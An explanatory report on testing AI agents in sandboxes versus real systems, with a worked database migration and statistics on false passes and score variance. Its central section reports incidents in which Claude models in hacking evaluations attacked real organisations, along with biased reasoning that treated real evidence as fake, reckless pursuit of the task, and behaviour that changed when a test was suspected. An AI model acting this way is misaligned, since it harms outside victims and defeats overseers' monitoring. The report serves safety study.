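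Terraform, a widely used tool that creates cloud resources from configuration files, has a plan command that compares the files with the existing resources. If the plan lists a database for deletion when the agent meant only to rename it, the agent has a clear reason to stop. But the plan can miss problems such as a name that somebody else has taken or a permission that the account lacks. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) describes a template that passes format checks but then fails because it refers to an outdated machine image.

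A plan can also go out of date. If a person approves it at 10 a.m. and the agent applies it at 3 p.m., the resources may have changed in between. Terraform rejects a saved plan if Terraform's own record of the resources has changed since the plan was made, but a colleague's manual change on the provider's website does not alter that record. Making a new plan just before applying, and stopping if it differs from the approved one, removes most of this risk.

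Emulators make tests more repeatable partly by leaving out things that cause failures on the real system. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) replaced Amazon's cloud, AWS, with the emulator LocalStack in a benchmark. This removed network delays, request limits and account-specific restrictions. A configuration could pass there and still exceed a limit on a company's own AWS account. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) lists similar omissions in its emulation of AWS. The emulated load balancer also handled failures differently from Amazon's. The study therefore uses its measurements only to compare two versions of the platform, not to predict their speed on AWS.

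### Stored websites and live ones

An agent that fills in forms on other companies' websites rarely has a staging copy, so researchers test on replicas or on the live sites. *WebHarbor* (2026) presents replicas of the 15 sites in WebVoyager, a set of 643 live-web tasks. Four agents scored between 4.4 and 18.8 points higher on the replicas than on the live sites. They ranked in the same order on both, which would happen by chance one time in 24, but the gaps between their scores changed. One Qwen model led GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on the live sites and by 1.7 on the replicas.

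Part of this gap has little to do with the agents' ability. In the same study, website changes had made 22 percent of WebVoyager's tasks outdated, and bot detection blocked about 38 percent of the tasks in another live set, Online-Mind2Web. *Back to Basics* (2026) removed 107 outdated or impossible tasks from WebVoyager, which raised the same agent's score from 60.3 to 69.2 percent. In *WebFovea* (2026), 16 of 100 live tasks were on sites the researchers could not reach, and 13 had reference answers that were outdated or used a different definition. Blocked access still matters to someone who wants to use the agent on those sites, so a report should count it, but separately from the agent's mistakes.

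A site change can also break the checker while the agent still does the task correctly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. Many of OSWorld's checks for the Chrome browser look for particular elements in a page's code, and changes to the sites' layout, addresses and functions had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points, which is the largest drop the broken tasks could have caused, since 13 of 46 is 28 percent.

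Their checklist recommends freezing the environment when a benchmark comes out. This keeps the checker working, but a frozen site, like a pinned image, misses later updates. *PersonaTrail* (2026) uses live sites and replays recorded paths through them to find tasks that no longer work. A task stays in the set if at least three replays reach the expected page. Otherwise, a model tries the task with the answer supplied to check whether it is still possible.

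Tests of purchases and applications on live sites need a way to avoid placing real orders. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let agents work on 144 live websites but blocked the final request and graded its contents. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3 percent of 153 tasks, well below its scores on older benchmarks. The older benchmarks also used different tasks, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of live sites alone. With six of the eight models, many failed runs reached the confirmation page but never submitted. A pass doesn't show that the site would have accepted the order, because the request was blocked before reaching it.

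### A database migration from start to finish

In an invented example, an online shop stores order totals as decimals, such as 19.99, and an agent has to convert them to whole cents, such as 1,999. The shop's PostgreSQL database holds 2 million orders. The agent adds a new column for the converted totals and leaves the old one alone, because if it overwrote the old totals, an accidental second run would multiply them by 100 again. The shop's program will fill in both columns for new orders but keep reading the old one until the end of the conversion.

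The agent first runs the migration on a restored copy of last night's backup, with customers' personal details removed. The migration takes 40 minutes, and the agent runs a query to confirm that every new value is 100 times the old one. However, the copy has no other users. Adding a column requires a brief lock on the whole table. If a long report is using the table on the live database, the migration has to wait, and customers' requests queue behind it. The agent therefore sets the migration to stop if it cannot get the lock within two seconds.

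In a single transaction, the script locks the version record, checks that the database structure is still at version 41, as it was on the copy, and that the new column doesn't exist, then adds the column and changes the version to 42. If a colleague's migration has already produced version 42, the script stops without changing anything, and the agent has to test again on a newer copy. The approval for the change is in a separate system, so the script has to check it just before the transaction. In the forced tests by Zheng and colleagues, a separate authorisation check of this kind missed approvals that somebody withdrew between the check and the action.

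After the shop has released the program that fills both columns, the agent converts 1 percent of the existing orders, or 20,000. It picks them at random, because the oldest 20,000 might all come from one country.

A different program then reads the results through its own read-only account and compares them with the payment provider's records. It finds 140 orders that don't match, all in Japanese yen. The yen has no cents, so the migration turned 2,000 yen into 200,000. The query on the copy missed this because, like the mock in the earlier payment example, it contained the agent's mistake.

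Reading back should also cover what the action was meant to leave unchanged. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts unauthorised changes in runs that completed the user's request. A check of only the requested result would miss these changes. Here, the second program confirms that the old column is intact and that no existing order outside the sample has a new value.

The agent stops and can easily undo its work by emptying the new column. No customer has seen a wrong total, because the shop still reads the old column. The conversion needs correcting in both the migration and the shop's program before the agent tries again. It then converts 1 percent of orders, then 10 percent and then all of them. The larger stages matter because a small sample misses rare faults. A fault that affects one order in 100,000 has only an 18 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 20,000.

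When all the totals match, the shop can start reading the new column. It can still switch back as long as the program fills in both columns. Deleting the old column removes that option, so it should come last, after days or weeks of normal use. After that, the old column exists only in backups, and restoring the whole database from one would lose every order placed since that backup was made. Some actions, such as emailing customers, can't be undone, and the main way to limit the damage is to try them on a small group first.

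### Success messages and lost replies

A success message usually confirms one step, not the effect the user wanted. Kubernetes reports a deployment as "configured" once it has stored the new settings, before the new containers have started. When a conditional update matches no rows, PostgreSQL reports "UPDATE 0" rather than an error, so an agent that looks only for errors will mistake a blocked change for a completed one. In *WebPageBench* (2026), where the test pages record every relevant event, agents declared success far more often than the record confirmed.

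A request that times out may have succeeded, as in the payment example, but it may also have never arrived or still be running. The following steps deal with all three cases:

1. Before sending the request, give it a unique identifier that the server will store with the result.
2. After a timeout, look for the effect itself. Read the main database and not a replica, since a replica may be some seconds behind.
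3. If the effect is there, continue with the normal reading back.
4. If it is missing, make sure that the first request is no longer running. PostgreSQL can list its active commands.
5. Retry only in a form that cannot take effect twice, with the same identifier and a condition that the change is not already in place.
6. If the outcome is still unclear, stop and give a person the log.

The condition in step 5 matters because an action's other preconditions can remain true after it has succeeded. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a schema migration required a compatible structure and a valid approval, and both were still true after the migration ran. Without a check for the finished change, a retry could apply it again. Checking only for an identifier was not enough, because it missed changes that somebody else had made without one.

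In the shop's migration, a lost reply during the conversion does little harm because the agent can recalculate the new column from the old one and get the same values. If it had overwritten the totals, it would have to find out which orders it had already multiplied before continuing.

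## When the agent is wrong about whether the system is real

The checks described so far assume that the operator knows which system the agent is working on and has described it correctly to the agent. That assumption failed in several tests of hacking skill in 2026. Anthropic's Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have internet access and broke into systems belonging to real organisations.

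### Four incidents in seven runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, which found three incidents in six runs. The tests were all capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic had left the models with internet access. The instructions set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

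In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The first search had missed the January transcript. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, most of them from other kinds of work, found nothing else as severe. The 141,006 runs are those in which internet access was possible, whether or not a model came across a real system, so these figures don't give a rate of misbehaviour.

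| Model | Runs | What its written reasoning said about the target | How the run went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company, which it mostly took to be part of the exercise | It continued the attack in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Possibly real, then simulated | It continued until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Part of a replica of the internet, then a real company | It stopped after recognising the company |
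| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Machines belonging to the exercise | It tried eight times to abort, but the command didn't work |

The models caused real but limited harm. Opus 4.7 obtained several hundred rows of a company's live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used one security company's credentials to reach more of that company's systems. By the end of July, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations in the first review, and neither had noticed anything.

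### Genuine signs read as fakes

Here, a model's belief means what it states in its reasoning and answers, to the extent that its actions are consistent with it. Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet. It reasoned that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity, although they were genuine. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

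When automated security scanners began installing the package, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. The research model spent much longer considering whether the system was real, and ran tests. A certificate matched the genuine one exactly, but replies seemed too fast for a real connection and a well-known public file store seemed to be missing. The model concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet.

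Bayes' rule shows why the date was such poor evidence:

odds of a simulation after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if simulated) / P(evidence if real)

People use a model after its training data end, so a real system would normally show a date later than those data. Such a date is about as likely in a sandbox as in a real system, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the agent should hardly change its odds that the system is real.

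The instruction that there was no internet access justified strong initial odds in favour of a simulation. Suppose they were 99 to 1. Three independent signs, each five times as likely on the real internet, would reduce them to 99 to 125, which is a 44 percent chance of a simulation. An agent that read the evidence honestly could therefore start out badly wrong and still become doubtful fairly soon, and the incident runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

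### Honest mistake or biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as intended. The models had received false information about their environment, and such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target doesn't prove that a system is real. One fictional company shared its name with a real one. The newest of the three models had stopped on its own, which the company cautiously took as a sign of progress. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher, who welcomed the disclosure but was concerned that nobody seemed to be monitoring the tests as they ran.

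By September Anthropic had changed its mind and identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had said.

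An agent can act recklessly without being wrong about whether its target is real. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. In a later interview about its plan, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. Asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 2 percent or less. Even a 5 percent chance of attacking a stranger's system is a good reason to stop when the agent can gain only a flag in an exercise.

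The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The misconfiguration gave the models internet access, and the later tests concern how the models behaved once they had it.

### Testing what the evidence changed

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic's researchers showed each output from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted new evidence that way only three times, in about 1 percent of its actions. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the fresh copies had to answer the question, whereas the original could ignore it and did so 27 percent of the time. But in the other 72 percent, it described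 the outputs as part of a simulation. For the research model's period of testing, the corresponding figures were 66 and 31 percent.

The researchers also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it said yes in up to 88 percent of answers. That share later fell almost to zero, though the evidence was no weaker. It rose back to about 40 percent after the software replaced the long history with a summary, which suggests that the accumulated history contributed to the drop.

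In another test, the researchers edited the transcript and had the model continue from there repeatedly. When they added clearer signs of a real system at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. The share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 percent of reruns.

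Opus 4.7 responded mainly to information about permission. It acted against the real company in 69 percent of reruns from the unedited transcript, and in 67 percent when the researchers added a registration record showing that the business was several years old. The figure fell to 23 percent when they added a notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading without changing anything. It fell to zero when they added a note from the operator prohibiting access. The model already accepted that the target was real, so further proof made little difference, but it had assumed that it had permission. When asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that nobody had.

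The reruns also weaken the hopeful part of the July account. When the researchers restarted the research model from the moment it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would do so within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. But if the same reasoning governed each decision, it might never back off. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

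These experiments have limits. A model restarted mid-transcript inherits everything it has already done. In the longer reruns, another model invented the outputs, and language models graded most of the results. Tools that read a model's internal activity found some signs of unspoken doubt in Mythos 5, but they can produce false explanations, and the researchers treat this evidence as weak. The comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts are more reliable than any single percentage, because a badly calibrated grader would affect both.

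### The British case, with the internet open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given the models internet access, as it normally did for hacking tests at the time. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these 10 runs, out of its 43 in total. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's open-source project. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

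In August, the institute said it was unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments on this question. The researchers took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 would see when resuming the task and added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model then continued the task in a simulated environment. Separately, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer.

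With about four added statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. An agent's sensible answer to a question about its situation is therefore poor evidence of what it will do when it returns to work. Five other models also attacked in conditions where they said the attack would do real harm, but that result depends partly on how the question was worded. When models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what they said and what they did was clear in just three, all Claude models.

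The model had been far easier to stop in Anthropic's test, where one plain sentence was enough. Where the information appeared may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its sentence in the latest output, while the British researchers put theirs in a summary of past work. Anthropic also found that a reminder of the exercise's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the model's most recent input, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

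Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 treated an instruction file for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, although many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 12 percent, it cited the year 2026. In 17 percent, it argued that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because a proper exercise would never permit an attack on an outsider. That follows only if the attack was part of the exercise. All the invalid arguments were for a simulation. Incompetence probably doesn't explain this, because it would have led to some invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, and less capable Claude models made fewer invalid arguments.

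The two organisations shared and discussed their findings, so their conclusions were not wholly independent. But AISI ran its own experiments on its own incident and reached much the same view of Mythos 5.

### What a replica can show

Seven runs are too few to compare models, and nobody wants to cause more incidents deliberately. Both organisations therefore built replicas in which a language model simulates the internet and responds to everything the tested model does. In Anthropic's main scenario, the exercise cannot be solved within its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outside system, in 82 percent of its 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent of runs and the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

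Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the model that runs the replica actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the agent stated that something was fake. In 76 percent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24 percent it accepted the systems as real but took the people for bots or actors. A more basic difficulty is that these statements, which were false on the real internet, were true in the replica.

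Three invented agents show why this matters.

| Invented agent | Harmful runs in the replica | Harmful runs on a real system |
|---|---|---|
| Notices real flaws in the replica in 30% of runs, and attacks only then | 30% | 0% |
| Decides in 30% of runs that everything is simulated, whatever the evidence, and then attacks | 30% | 30% |
| Suspects a test of its conduct in 90% of replica runs and behaves well; otherwise attacks half the time | 5% | 50% |

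Results from the replica don't distinguish between the first two agents. The third agent, which never suspects a test when it is on a real system, looks the safest in the replica but is the most dangerous. More runs would make the figures in the middle column more precise, but no closer to those in the right column. The results would be repeatable, but whether they transfer to the real system depends on how the agent tells the two environments apart, which the replica changes.

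Making the replica more realistic helps only up to a point. A perfect replica would give the agent nothing to notice, so its behaviour would carry over to the real system. In practice, messages written by a language model may sound like one, and the tested models are getting better at spotting such signs. Testers also cannot confirm that a replica is good enough by asking the model, because Mythos 5's answers bore little relation to its actions.

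Reruns of the original transcripts partly avoid this problem, because everything up to the restart came from real systems. When restarted from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23 percent of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent, and Opus 5 in 100 percent. In the research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never held back. The newer models were tested on only a single turn after another model's actions, so the results suggest some improvement but don't show how these models would behave over a whole run.

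The replicas are still useful for finding out what a model is willing to do. If a model attacks outsiders whenever it decides they are simulated, it is safe only if it never mistakes real outsiders for simulated ones. Models do make this kind of mistake outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that its models appeared to think they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of internal use. They recommend counting bad behaviour in a replica as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

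### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects the systems are fake may attack more freely than it would in real use, so the test overstates the danger. A separate suspicion, that somebody is checking its conduct, may lead it to behave better than usual, so the test understates the danger.

AISI measured both in a larger evaluation with 100 simulated exercises. It counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The last column gives the share of runs in which the model's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated.

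| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's result is the hardest to interpret. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, the model attempted such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It nearly always said, correctly, that its results were made up, so it might act differently on a real network. But the attacks were outside its assigned task whether or not the network was real.

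For most of the other models, the British researchers think such statements were too rare to undermine the main findings. These models often questioned whether particular services were simulated, but more often said the services were real.

Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct, in only 2 percent of runs. When asked afterwards about the exercise's purpose, it identified such a test 45 percent of the time. The newer Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, suspected an alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall in the attack rate, from 60 percent to about zero, reflects better behaviour rather than better detection of tests.

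A third possible explanation for a low rate is that practical obstacles stopped the model from completing an attack. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 didn't complete one, their reasoning mainly cited such obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, while Opus 5's mainly cited harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, but it might complete some in an environment where an attack is easier. Opus 4.8 also reached the limit on how much text it could process in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8 percent rate might have been higher in longer runs.

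The rates of 1 and 0.3 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are far below the 31 and 33 percent in Anthropic's replica. Most of the gap could come from different definitions, since Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, while the table above counts only the last stage of one kind of attack. The exercises also differed. Neither pair of figures is an estimate of how often these models would attack a real system.

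### Safety that does not depend on the agent's guess

An operator's claim that a sandbox is closed needs testing like any other claim about the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox.

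A simple version of the test is to try to reach a server that the operator controls, first from the sandbox and then from every other machine the agent can use. The other machines matter because the research model's route to the internet went through its practice targets. Every attempt should fail. But they would also fail if the server were down or its address were misspelled, so the operator should also try from an ordinary connection, where the attempt should succeed.

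Anthropic also recommends having the tested model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. The search should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

Testers should also confirm that the exercise has a solution and give the agent a working way to give up. In two of the four incidents, the models searched elsewhere after the intended target had become unreachable. When the researchers added an option to give up to the research model's instructions, the model abandoned the task in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up, and might have done no harm if its abort command had worked.

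Instructions should state which systems the agent may use, what it may do to them and what is off limits. Anthropic advises writing "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox turns out to have internet access, the first sentence still applies, but the second is false and gives the agent a reason to think the internet it has found is fake. The limits should probably be repeated during a long task, since their effect faded within a few turns in the reruns. Even a fresh reminder failed one time in ten, so instructions can't replace a technical barrier.

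Monitoring software should not rely on the agent's account either. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviewed transcripts afterward, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. A monitor that compares each action and connection with a written list of permitted systems doesn't need to determine whether the agent is in a simulation. The monitor should also be able to stop the run, because a review the next day comes too late to protect the owner of any outside system the agent reaches.

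These precautions also apply to ordinary work. Suppose an operator tells an agent that it is cleaning up a staging copy, but a configuration file still holds the address and password of the live database. The agent may delete real records because it has good reason to think they are copies. A better prompt wouldn't change the address, but if the sandbox doesn't contain the live database's password, the deletion fails whatever the agent believes. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets the same standard for AISI's own tests, whose environments have to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

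## From sandbox results to a decision: comparing agents and releasing changes

Even with repeatable checks and a well-isolated sandbox, someone still has to decide whether to release a change or which agent to use. A pass makes it more likely that a change will work on the target system. How much more likely depends on how often wrong changes also pass, which testing inside the sandbox alone cannot measure.

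### What a pass is worth

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 changes, and 800 are right, meaning they will work on the target system. The sandbox passes 95 percent of the right changes. How far a pass can be trusted then depends on the share of wrong changes that also pass.

| Share of wrong changes that pass | Right changes that pass | Wrong changes that pass | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
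| 20% | 760 | 40 | 95.0% |
| 60% | 760 | 120 | 86.4% |

This is an application of Bayes' rule. If b is the share of changes that are right, s the pass rate of right changes and f the pass rate of wrong ones, then

P(right | pass) = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

A pass multiplies the odds that a change is right by s/f. The odds here start at 4 to 1, so a pass raises them to 19 to 1 if f is 20 percent, but only to 6.3 to 1 if f is 60 percent.

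Even in the same sandbox, a change that passes is less likely to be right when the agent is weaker or the tasks are harder. If only 400 of the 1,000 changes are right, 76 percent of the changes that pass are right when f is 20 percent, and 51 percent when f is 60 percent.

Incorrect work can pass the tests on many tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on faulty graders, cites an experiment in which an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed on 28.5 percent of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. Because the attacker was looking for such patches, this figure does not estimate f for ordinary work.

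### What more runs and more attempts can add

Suppose f is 60 percent and the operator now requires three passes in a row. If each wrong change has an independent 60 percent chance of passing each run, about 43 of the 200 wrong changes get through. If the right changes also fail at random, about 686 of them get through, and 94 percent of the accepted changes are right.

The result is different if wrong changes pass because the sandbox differs from the target system. In the billing example from the first section, the faulty patch passes every time because the sandbox runs on UTC and the server does not. If all 120 passing wrong changes are like this, they all pass all three runs. Some right changes still fail by chance, so the share of accepted changes that are right falls slightly, from 86 to 85 percent. If one run with the target's settings caught 90 of the 120 and rejected no right changes,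 96 percent of the remaining passes would be right.

An agent that keeps writing new solutions until one passes has a related problem. On a hard task, perhaps only 5 percent of its attempts are right. If right attempts pass 95 percent of the time (s) and wrong ones pass 20 percent of the time (f), a passing attempt is right only 20 percent of the time, however many failures came before it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programming tasks. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder ones that remained, a pass was more likely to be wrong. When wrong passes are penalized, the best number of attempts is often small. Weaker models also produced more wrong solutions that passed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated this relationship on largely the same programming problems and on one new set, CodeContests.

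### Putting a limit on false passes

An operator can estimate the share of passes that are wrong by replaying a random sample of passing changes on the target system, or on a copy that matches it in the relevant respects. In the example, 5 percent of passes are wrong if f is 20 percent, and 13.6 percent are wrong if f is 60 percent. Twenty replays would have about a 64 percent chance of turning up at least one failure in the first case and about a 95 percent chance in the second.

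If every replay succeeds, the true rate of failure may still be above zero. The earlier formula for the number of reruns, solved for the failure rate r, gives the 95 percent upper limit after n successes and no failures:

r = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

This gives a limit of 4.95 percent for 59 successes, just under 3 percent for 99 and 1 percent for 299. One failure in 59 replays raises the limit to 7.8 percent, and an operator who allows for one failure needs 157 replays to get below 3 percent. The operator should choose the sample size in advance and count every failure, because stopping at a convenient moment makes the limit too low.

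The formula also applies only if the cases are independent and the difference could affect each of them. Suppose an operator replays 300 passing changes on the New York server and sees no failures, which gives a limit of 1 percent. If only 20 of the changes handle dates, the time zone could not have made the other 280 fail, and the limit for changes that do handle dates is 13.9 percent. The 1 percent figure is still valid as an average for future work with the same mix of changes, but it is misleading for the next change to the billing dates.

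For this reason, the offline-grading study by Ding and colleagues supports a limit of 4.95 percent, based on 59 affected patches, rather than the 1.06 percent that all 281 would give. Ding and colleagues also calculated that even if all 91 Go tasks available to them had produced no rejections, the limit per task would have been 3.24 percent. Counting the affected cases before starting shows whether they are rare enough to need deliberate sampling.

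### Evidence from review and later fixes

A project's developers may reject a change even if it works on the target system. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review patches without knowing who had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches that had been merged, so METR scaled the agents' results to that baseline.

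After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' test-passing patches. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, while others did not fix the problem or broke other code. The figure probably does not apply to current agents in ordinary use, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents could not respond to comments.

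Later repairs provide evidence from real use. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days each. They looked for later fixes to the same files, then used a language model, checked against human labels, to decide whether each fix repaired the original change. By this measure, 4.5 percent of the agents' changes needed a fix. Within the same projects and period, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times those for human changes (95 percent interval 1.10 to 2.39).

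The 4.5 percent figure probably underestimates defects. The defects Patel and colleagues collected had gone unrepaired for a median of 88 days, so a 30-day window would have missed most of them. Still, any team can track its own changes this way, and half of the fixes that appeared within 30 days came in the first week.

### How much an agent's results vary

Deciding whether to release a patch means judging one finished piece of work, while choosing an agent means predicting its future work. The same agent can do a task well one day and badly the next.

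In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six agents on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. This produced 60,000 trajectories, or records of complete attempts. An agent's best and worst scores across ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which in theory removes the randomness.

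Small differences early in an attempt can lead to different outcomes. In two attempts at one Django task, the model Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then searched a single file in one attempt and a whole directory in the other. The single-file search led to a patch in the wrong place, which failed, while the directory search led to a correct patch.

The number of runs needed to compare two agents depends on the gap between them and on the standard deviation σ of their scores from run to run. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap Δ at the 5 percent significance level, each agent needs about

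n = 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)²

The median σ was 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point gap therefore takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. When both agents attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task can reduce the number of runs needed.

The average score may also be the wrong measure. With one of the two agent programs, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent all five times. The 52.9 percent figure matters to a team that can reliably recognise a good attempt, and the 15.5 percent figure to a team that runs the agent unattended.

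*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied a single task in more depth, in which agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The researchers ran each of six combinations of agent program and model 52 times. When two combinations were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. Telling the agent programs apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

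Yet three attempts produced a better result than one, because the researchers could keep the best. They first had to reject attempts that broke the rules on using the data. Only 10 of the 312 attempts broke them, but those included the seven highest scores. On flights from the following year, the agents' programs kept only a third of their improvement. A team that picks the best attempt by its sandbox score should expect to lose some of the gain in real use.

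Even a few runs can be enough to establish large differences between agents. *Accelerate Bench* ran eight agents three times on each task, and the same agents came first, second and last in every round. But the third and fourth agents, which averaged 26.2 and 25.6 percent, swapped places between rounds.

Comparisons also need matching set-ups. Epoch AI reports that changing only the agent program altered SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, and resource limits alone accounted for the 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench. A result from a single run can look more exact than it is. Jarmak describes an experiment that reported scores to three decimal places without repeated runs. The difference between the methods later fell to 0.0035, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, so there may have been no difference.

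### Small gains on different machines

A benchmark's reference results may also depend on the machine. In the replay described earlier, *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* ran the reference patches for 740 tasks three times on each of the four machines and checked whether each patch still met the benchmark's rule for a valid speed improvement in all twelve runs.

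| Benchmark | Patches valid in all twelve replays | Median change in running time | Typical variation between replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 39 of 102 | −54.20% | 3.81 points |
| SWE-Perf | 11 of 140 | −0.03% | 1.41 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 411 of 498 | −56.04% | 2.41 points |

SWE-Perf varied least between replays, but it had the smallest share of valid patches because its typical improvement was close to zero. The other two benchmarks varied more, but their improvements were usually far larger than the variation.

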